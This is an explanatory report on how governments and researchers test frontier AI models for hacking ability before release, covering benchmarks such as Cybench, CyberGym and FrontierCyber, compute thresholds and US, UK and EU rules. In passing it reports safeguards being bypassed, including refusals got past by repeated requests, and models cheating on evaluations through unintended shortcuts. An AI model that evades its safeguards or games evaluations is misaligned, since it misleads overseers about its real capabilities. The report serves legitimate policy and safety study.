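# Government Testing of Closed Frontier AI Models for Hacking Capability Before Release, and the Use of Benchmarks to Decide Which Models Qualify

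## What a government hacking test is and what a benchmark score means

In pre-release testing, a government body examines an AI model before its developer gives it to outside users. Examiners look at, among other things, the model's hacking ability, meaning how well it can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. They usually measure this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so they can compare models. The United States also uses such a benchmark to decide which models qualify for voluntary government review before release. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, a model that reaches a classified threshold of hacking ability counts as a "covered frontier model", and its developer can volunteer it for this review.

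### Closed models, open-weight models and the moment of release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its capabilities depend largely on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

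The difference determines what a developer can still do after release. With a closed model, the developer can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a safeguard when someone finds a way round it, and withdraw the model altogether. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, explains that an open-weight release ends those options permanently, because users can strip out the safeguards and copies then circulate on private machines beyond anyone's monitoring. (The study also lists real benefits of open weights, such as private hosting and some kinds of safety research.)

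It makes sense to test both open-weight and closed models before release. For an open-weight model, this is the developer's last chance to act on a bad result, while the developer of a closed model can still act after release. Even so, attackers can use a closed model from the day it becomes generally available until somebody notices a problem, and defenders who learn of its abilities only at release have no time to prepare.

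Three government bodies matter most here. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of frontier models since 2023. Its first public overview draws on two years of government-led testing, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from the standards agency that houses CAISI. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, decides which models are covered frontier models. The choice of the NSA was contentious. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*,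 a June 2026 guide from an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, notes that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluating.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* attributes the change to an order of 29 September 2026 that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch.

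### Three kinds of test

Capture-the-flag tasks are the oldest of the common formats. Testers set up a small system with a weakness and hide a string of text, the flag, where only someone who exploits the weakness can reach it. A model solves the task when it produces the flag. The score is the share of attempts that succeed. AISI reports scores at four difficulty levels that correspond to human experience: technical people with little security knowledge, apprentices with roughly one to three years in the field, practitioners with three to ten, and experts with more than ten. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the Anthropic model succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

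That is a success rate on isolated puzzles. A real intrusion combines dozens of steps across many machines, and a model that does well on individual steps can still fail to complete the whole sequence. Scores at the hardest level can also depend on only a few tasks. The 70-task version of the suite that AISI uses for comparisons over time has only eight expert-level tasks, so a single task can move the expert score by as much as 12.5 percentage points.

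AISI also converts results on these tasks into a length of time. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert (for a little over a third of them, it timed real experts), then calculates how long a task can get before the model's success rate drops below a chosen level, such as 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains what one such figure means. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 should solve four out of five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble AISI's own and the model has a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. The 16-minute figure has no definite meaning without those conditions. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and testers cap them to limit how much computing it can do.

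In another kind of test, the model looks for flaws in real software. If the testers use flaws that people have already documented, the score is again a share of a known total. If they want flaws that nobody has reported, there is no known total, so the result is a count of findings. Somebody has to confirm each finding, and the count depends on how much code the model searched and how carefully other people had searched it before. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview is exceptionally good at discovering bugs that others had missed. A confirmed flaw in software that people use is stronger evidence of practical ability than a solved puzzle, but it is much harder to turn into a number that ranks two models fairly.

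A cyber range is a simulated computer network meant to test whether a model can carry out an entire attack, in which each step opens the way to the next. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Results are usually reported as the number of attempts that complete the attack or the average number of steps completed. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never completed the attack and averaged 16 steps. A regulator who counted only full completions would miss that Opus 4.6 got halfway through the attack on average.

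Ranges are easier to attack than real networks in some important ways. In AISI's ranges, the attacker started inside the network and faced no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems once it had access to the network, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

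Failures on a range also need interpretation. Mythos Preview did not complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's range for operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment). It got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the result gave no evidence about its skill with industrial machinery. AISI notes that knowing where a model stalled is not enough to tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

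### Why the same model gets different scores

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. It includes the instructions they write, the tools they give the model, the number of attempts they allow and the computing budget. A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools and lets it act in steps, and a better scaffold can raise a score without any change to the model.

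Testers sometimes limit models in ways that lower their scores. For its time estimates, AISI allows every model only 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold, so that results from different years stay comparable. AISI acknowledges that this understates what recent models can do. Under the token cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in the suite on every attempt. When AISI lifted the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt too. Without a cap, the leading models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate a time figure for them. This is an example of saturation, the point at which a benchmark stops separating the best models.

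The ranges allow a far larger budget of 100 million tokens per run, and the strongest models' scores were still rising when the tokens ran out. AISI estimates that such a run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. A moderately funded attacker could therefore spend much more than the testers did, so a model may be able to do more for an attacker than it did in the test.

The model may also change between tests. Some weeks after its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model). AISI reported that the newer version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier one, and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Testing early gives a government more time, but the model it tests may be weaker than the one the public will get. US officials seem to have had this in mind. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported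 that they encouraged companies to hand over models as close to public release as possible.

Most of these effects push scores down, so a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough, while a high score on a sound test shows that the model has the ability. The exception is cheating, which raises a score when a model reaches the answer by an unintended shortcut and gets credit for a skill it did not use. CAISI has published research on cheating in evaluations of AI agents.

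A rule that relies on a benchmark has a trigger, the fact that starts a review, and a threshold, the level at which the rule applies. The trigger might be a benchmark score or the amount of computation used to train the model. Suppose the threshold were a perfect result on AISI's six longest tasks. GPT-5.5 would fall below it with 2.5 million tokens per task and meet it with more. A threshold is therefore only as definite as the test conditions specified with it: the tools, the token budget, the number of attempts and the version of the model.

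### Capability, safeguards and harm

People debating AI and hacking often conflate three separate questions: how capable a model is, whether its safeguards hold, and whether releasing it would do net harm. A capability benchmark measures only capability.

Safeguards are measures to keep people from using an ability the model has. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, monitor accounts and ban some users. Testers assess safeguards by trying to get past them. This is a different exercise from setting the model a puzzle, so AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* evaluates safeguards as well as capabilities. In November 2025, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards around half the time when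 they had ten attempts. A hacking score doesn't measure this, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how often attackers succeed.

Filters and monitoring work only while the developer controls access to a model, and a user who holds the weights of an open-weight model can often undo its refusal training with little trouble. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's tasks, AISI had little need to undo the training and just repeated the request a few times.

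Net harm depends on many facts outside the model, including how well likely targets defend themselves, who will have access, and what models already on the market can do. It also depends on how much defenders gain, since the skill that helps attackers find flaws also helps defenders find the ones they need to repair. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June 2026 by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, relays the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. This is a fair objection to reading a benchmark score as a forecast of disaster. It is much weaker as evidence that the ability is harmless, because GPT-5.5 was a closed model whose developer could restrict misuse, and it had been available for only weeks.

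### What is public about the US scheme

The White House's public executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a classified benchmarking process and lets the NSA director decide which models the scheme covers. It directs officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to models for up to 30 days before other early users. It states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

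The framework's contents are known only from press accounts. People who had attended White House briefings, or had heard about them, told Axios in August 2026 that the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security. They said it does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". It does not cover open models, whose release nobody can reverse.

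The tests and the threshold are classified. The order does not make the framework document classified, but the administration has chosen not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official confirmed that the tests were final but did not immediately say what metrics the government would use or how it would report results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). The NSA's deputy director spoke about the programme later that month but did not name the participating companies, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

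A lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act has so far revealed little. The government blacked out nearly everything of substance in the first 132 pages it released, some of which the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) reproduced in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents. Nobody outside the process can therefore check whether the classified benchmark resembles AISI's tests, or what tools and token budget models are given when they are scored on it.

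## 2023 to 2025: training computation as the first trigger, and the first voluntary tests

The first US rule for singling out frontier models used a public threshold for training computation. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an order that required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The European Union and California later adopted their own thresholds based on training computation. In 2024 the US and UK governments began testing models before release under voluntary agreements with individual companies.

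### Three rules that count operations

Engineers measure the computation used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations on decimal numbers. A standard estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below the other two.

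| Rule | Models it picks out | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | Over 10²⁶ operations, or over 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
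| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Published safety information, incident reports | In force |

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined the models of concern partly by what they could do. One example was a model that enables powerful hacking operations by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses. Such a model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. The order left the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions and applied a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations until it did.

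The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of their own safety tests, including tests of how well a model found software vulnerabilities. The reporting rule did not require them to submit a model for government testing or wait for permission to release it.

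The order also used the same figure as a direct proxy for hacking potential. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with abilities useful for malicious hacking. Until the department decided which models those were, a model qualified if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would need 10⁶ seconds, or just under 12 days, to reach the threshold.

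President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), a paper published the following month, reports that no known model had crossed 10²⁶ operations by then.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 with the same computation threshold, and it counts later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) towards the total. Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model, and must normally tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which can include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The law does not set up state testing, and it provides no way to cover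 a model below the threshold, however good that model is at hacking.

### The EU's other route

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risks". The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose models, describes these as risks specific to the most advanced models that can have a significant impact on the EU market. A developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

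A model below the computation threshold can qualify too. Under the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, training data and number of users, and "the benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities of the model". A hacking benchmark could therefore contribute to a designation, although the annex doesn't name one or set a score.

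The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. That level rises whenever a better model appears, while the 10²⁵ threshold stays the same until the Commission amends it.

*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission's research service published in October 2025, proposes a way to apply the relative standard. The method reduces models' scores on a varied set of existing benchmarks to a compact measure of capability. It does this with principal components analysis, a statistical technique that finds the few dimensions along which scores tend to rise and fall together. Evaluators would update the results every six months. Such a measure should identify the strongest general models, but it could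 miss a model whose hacking ability far exceeded its other skills.

The fixed threshold quickly became outdated. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and EU governments. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. The duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

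### Why governments chose computation

A developer knows roughly how much computation a model will take before the model exists, because chips for large training runs must be reserved well in advance. The EU relies on this early estimate. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of when a model meets the threshold or when they can foresee that it will, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Testers can't run a hacking benchmark until the model exists, which may leave them only weeks before release.

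The count of training computation is also harder to dispute than a hacking score, which depends on the test conditions. Two engineers with the same training records should arrive at similar totals, though they could disagree about what to include. The EU's recital includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as the main training run.

Computation also had some value as a predictor. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves as its developer uses more computation to train it. But these laws mostly describe how well a model predicts text, and inferring its hacking ability from that takes a further step. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training computation a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and recommends it largely because it is relatively easy to measure.

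### What the count misses

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If improvements halved the amount needed every year, then after three years a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations using only 1.25 × 10²⁵, far below the US and Californian thresholds. A fixed threshold therefore misses increasingly capable models. As developers use more computation, it also covers models that are no longer near the frontier.

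Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a related problem. The small model acquires much of the larger one's skill with a fraction of the computation. The EU's recital partly addresses this by counting the computation used to generate synthetic training data. But generating the data takes far less computation than training the larger model, which may belong to another company.

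The total excludes computation used when the model runs. With no change to its training, a model can solve problems it would otherwise fail if it works on them for longer. For example, GPT-5.5's results in AISI's tests improved when the testers lifted their token cap.

Specialised training may be the most serious problem with using a computation threshold to identify models that are good at hacking. A relatively small amount of extra training on security tasks could greatly improve a model's hacking while barely changing its total training computation. The 2023 order addressed this kind of problem in biology by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but it set no lower threshold for models trained on code or security work.

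The computer scientist Sara Hooker made a broader case against these rules in 2024, arguing that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Defenders of the thresholds concede much of this but reply that computation was only meant to select models for closer examination. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* accepts that the method is imprecise and describes its purpose as "pre-selecting" models for capability evaluations, reporting and monitoring. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) likewise treats the thresholds as an initial filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that they should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions, and that computation, capability and risk thresholds serve different purposes.

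This is a good answer to the complaint that the thresholds catch harmless models, because a later evaluation can clear them. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which may never be examined further. The EU can in principle close that gap by designating such models, if the Commission learns about them in time. The 2023 order let the Commerce Department replace the figure with other technical conditions, but President Trump revoked the order before the department did so.

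### The first voluntary agreements

The UK began testing first. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies and governments agreed on government testing of new models. Early in 2024, UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested a frontier model before its release but did not name the model.

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up after Biden's order, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements covered access to "major new models" before and after their public release, and joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work with its UK counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the two companies. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic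 Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

Because the companies had volunteered, the testers did not have to wait for a model to cross a computation threshold. If no known model had passed 10²⁶ operations by February 2025, then as far as the public knew, every model in the joint tests of late 2024 had been trained with too little computation to fall under the US reporting rule.

### The joint tests of late 2024

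The US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 before its release in December. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes the Claude results as the first the institutes had shared from parallel testing. The testing was "joint" in that each institute ran its own tests and the two compared methods and findings.

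The UK institute tested Claude's hacking ability with 47 capture-the-flag tasks (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Fifteen came from a public competition. Internal and external experts wrote the other 32 privately, partly to reduce the risk that the model had already seen them in training. Most of the tasks were at the two easiest levels, technical non-expert and apprentice.

The US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions. Each task came with the time the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. The model received the task and a record of its previous steps, proposed a command, received the result and repeated the process, up to a limit of 100 messages.

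Both institutes reported "Pass@10", the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. The measure suits hacking because an attacker can often check whether an attempt worked and try again if it didn't. It also produces much higher figures than a single attempt would. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

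For comparison, the institutes ran the same tests on models that were already available. They compared the new Claude with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the US tests also included o1-preview. They later used the new Claude as a reference model when testing o1.

| Tasks solved at least once in ten attempts | New Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
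|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, technical non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| US, Cybench | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |

o1's apprentice score has two figures because the o1 report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives it as 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results.

Most of the gaps are too small to rank the models. On Cybench, the new Claude solved 13 tasks (32.5%) and the best reference model solved 14 (35%). The lead of o1 is somewhat more certain than it looks from the percentages. Its 45% score had a standard error of eight percentage points, but o1 solved every task that any reference model had solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them had solved.

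The new Claude's own scores also rose between the reports, from 32.5% to 35% on Cybench and from 36% to 46% on the apprentice tasks in the UK tests. Chance may explain part of the rise. The number of apprentice tasks had also fallen from 14 to 13, and the institutes had adapted their scaffolds because o1 had difficulty using tools. They warned that their error bars did not reflect how much a different scaffold might change the results.

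None of the models came close to expert-level hacking. In both rounds, no model solved any of the 16 Cybench tasks that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes. When UK staff gave the new Claude hints on three tasks it had failed, it found part of each solution but could not finish.

For o1, specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect US networks, joined the US institute's experts in reading transcripts of the attempts. They gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and how the models might perform in real work. The NSA therefore took part in pre-release testing about 18 months before Executive Order 14409 gave its director the power to decide which models to cover.

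The institutes set no pass mark. They said in both reports that the results did not indicate whether a model was safe or appropriate to release, and that the scores might understate its abilities for reasons including limited time and the use of only one type of scaffold. They shared their initial findings with the companies before release, and the companies decided whether to release the models.

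### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The agreements and the institute both continued under the new president, but on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would be renamed CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quotes his complaint that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

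CAISI's new remit kept voluntary agreements and testing but narrowed the focus to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI also gained the tasks of assessing the abilities of adversaries' AI systems, looking for hidden backdoors in them, and representing US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), in a Harvard Kennedy School opinion piece, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness.

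The case for continuity is stronger for hacking tests, because cybersecurity was the first of the named risks and CAISI made new agreements with developers in May 2026. Carvao's reading fits the rest of the remit better. CAISI was to coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods and assessments, but it gained no power to require a test or delay a release.

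## 2024 to 2026: public hacking benchmarks and how soon models solved them

Cybench, the set of 40 puzzles that the US institute used in its late 2024 tests, was only a few months old at the time. Its designers at Stanford University intended it to stay relevant for years, but by April 2026 an Anthropic model had solved every Cybench task the company ran. Researchers had meanwhile begun building benchmarks from real software, and scores on those rose quickly too.

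### Cybench: staged puzzles

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses capture-the-flag tasks in six categories: cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its original code), forensics, exploitation and miscellaneous. It scores each task as solved or failed, but also splits tasks into smaller questions to show how far a model got.

In the first results, each of eight models got a single attempt of up to 15 steps per task. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most tasks, 7 of 40 (17.5%). Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. OpenAI's o1-preview answered almost 47% of the smaller questions when it got them one at a time, but solved only 10% of the tasks without that guidance.

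Most models still scored below 25% in late 2024, and the sharp rise came in the second half of 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. By November 2025 the top score was 82%. (The US institute's higher figures from late 2024 counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts worked.)

In June 2026 Chris Meserole told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every Cybench task. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose six members are large AI developers. His testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), slightly overstates the result. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks because of infrastructure limits, according to *Section 3*, an online digest of the company's report on the model. Mythos Preview solved the tasks on the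 first attempt, but AI World reports that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 100% with up to 30 attempts per task.

Anthropic had already called Cybench saturated by September 2026, when its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 omitted the benchmark and reported results from four other hacking evaluations.

### CyberGym: known flaws in real software

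*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the puzzles with 1,507 past flaws in 188 open-source projects. Google's automated testing service had found the flaws, and the projects' developers had since fixed them. The median task involves about 387,000 lines of code, much more than a typical puzzle.

In the main version of the test, the model receives the unrepaired code and a short description of the flaw. It must write an input, such as a file, that triggers the flaw when the program runs. Testers then run the input on the versions of the program from before and after the repair. The model succeeds if the fault appears only in the unrepaired version, which shows that the input triggered the described flaw.

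This scoring is objective but covers only part of hacking. It relies on automatic detectors that mainly catch memory errors in C and C++ programs, so it leaves out web applications, cryptographic weaknesses and logic errors. Triggering a fault also falls far short of taking control of a computer.

The designers chose known flaws because finding unknown ones depends heavily on chance, which makes it hard to measure. Earlier research on automated bug-hunting tools recommended 30 runs of 24 hours each for a fair comparison, which would cost too much with AI agents. When Wang and colleagues withheld the description, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded on only 3.5% of the tasks.

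The best reported score on the benchmark rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and June 2026. In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, with 11.9%. In a later version, GPT-5 scored highest, with 22.0% on a random sample of 300 tasks. In November 2025 Dawn Song, one of the benchmark's designers, reported a success rate of 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more attempts, apparently on the same benchmark (Song (2025), in *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*). By June 2026 the general model GPT-5.5 had reached 81.8%, Anthropic's Mythos 5 83.8% and OpenAI's security-focused GPT-5.5-Cyber 85.6%, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*.

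Scores may have little room to rise above that. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the right flaw, and suspected that the benchmark was already "essentially saturated". The instructions also don't make it very clear that only the described flaw counts. Anthropic reported that frontier models cause some kind of crash more than 95% of the time, so in many of the remaining failures the model may have found a different flaw. The security company depthfirst ran into similar problems, and its *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* warns that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than any real gain in skill.

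Many of the same researchers released a successor, *CyberGym-E2E*, in June 2026 (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026). It uses 920 flaws from 139 projects to test whether a model can find a flaw, prove that it exists and repair it.

### FrontierCyber: current products with no planted flaw

Later that month Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, released *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark whose targets are real products, many in their current versions. The targets include phones, routers, databases, hosted services and common software components. Irregular plants no flaws and doesn't tell the model where to look. For each challenge it sets a goal, such as reading a protected file, and the starting conditions, including access, tools and the time or token limit. The model proves success by producing a hidden string that it can get only by reaching the goal.

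Because these challenges have no planted flaw, Irregular cannot know in advance how hard each one is. It predicts difficulty from factors such as the system's complexity and how closely others have already examined the code, then sorts the challenges into four bands. After a run, experts check the model's work and give separate credit for partial progress, such as finding a genuine flaw without reaching the goal.

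Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the OpenAI model solved 19 of 197 challenges, or just under 10%. In Irregular's later report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of a set of 226 challenges (15%), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%).

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
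| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The predictions were not very accurate for these models. GPT-5.6 Sol did no worse on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The total is more informative than the bands, and stronger models could still score much higher, since GPT-6 Astra failed 140 challenges. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 solved no challenges when Irregular tested it (*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*).

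GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 10% and 15% come from different versions of the benchmark, so they don't show that the model improved. The targets are live products whose makers repair flaws over time, while knowledge of old flaws spreads. Irregular therefore freezes the benchmark in dated snapshots and compares only models that it ran on the same snapshot at the same time. These changes would complicate the use of a fixed threshold. For example, a rule covering models that solved at least 12% of FrontierCyber would have exempted GPT-5.6 Sol on the first snapshot and covered it on the second.

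### How fast the scores have risen

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months", according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. The hacking benchmarks fit this pattern. A model got a perfect score on Anthropic's subset of Cybench about 20 months after the benchmark was published, and scores on CyberGym were close to its practical ceiling after 12 months.

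Models solved ExploitBench even faster. It contains 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code, and it measures how far a model can get towards full control of that part. On 11 June 2026 Epoch AI listed it among the new benchmarks that models had not yet saturated. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%.

AISI tracks the pace of progress by estimating the length, in time, of the cyber tasks that models can complete unaided. In its December 2025 trends report, it estimated that this length had been doubling roughly every eight months, a rate at which it would almost triple in a year. Progress looked faster in spring 2026. AISI wrote in July that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began.

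David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents had passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. He also said that by the last quarter of 2025 the company considered those benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". The story doesn't include scores or name the benchmarks. Published scores for general-purpose models were well short of saturation at the time, with a best Cybench score of 82% in November 2025. Slater said that Armadin had used additional training and human expertise, so his claim, if accurate, shows how much a specialist team could add to the models of 2025.

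Two studies from RAND, a US research institute, also suggest that AI hacking ability has improved, without relying on a public leaderboard. The earlier study gave people AI tools from 2025 and found no statistically significant improvement in their hacking. Participants almost never solved the harder challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI agents with humans and concluded that the AI of April 2026 made offensive skills much more widely available, even to people without expertise. The studies can't give a precise rate of change because the first tested people with AI help and the second tested agents.

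### Why a model can be more dangerous than its score suggests

Saturated benchmarks hide how far the strongest models have pulled ahead. According to Epoch AI, sceptics thought GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and because scores on many benchmarks were too close to the maximum to show a difference. Newer benchmarks that were not yet saturated, including ExploitBench, showed a large gap between the two models in turning a known flaw into a working attack.

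Irregular points out that a saturated benchmark can still confirm that a model has reached a given level, and can still compare smaller models. A government could therefore keep using one to check whether a model has passed a fixed level, but not to find out how far beyond that level the model is or which of two leading models is stronger.

Weak elicitation also makes models look less dangerous than they are. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 7.7% on CyberGym with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with extensive reasoning. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, scored under 3%, partly because it kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation. An attacker could presumably have told it to continue.

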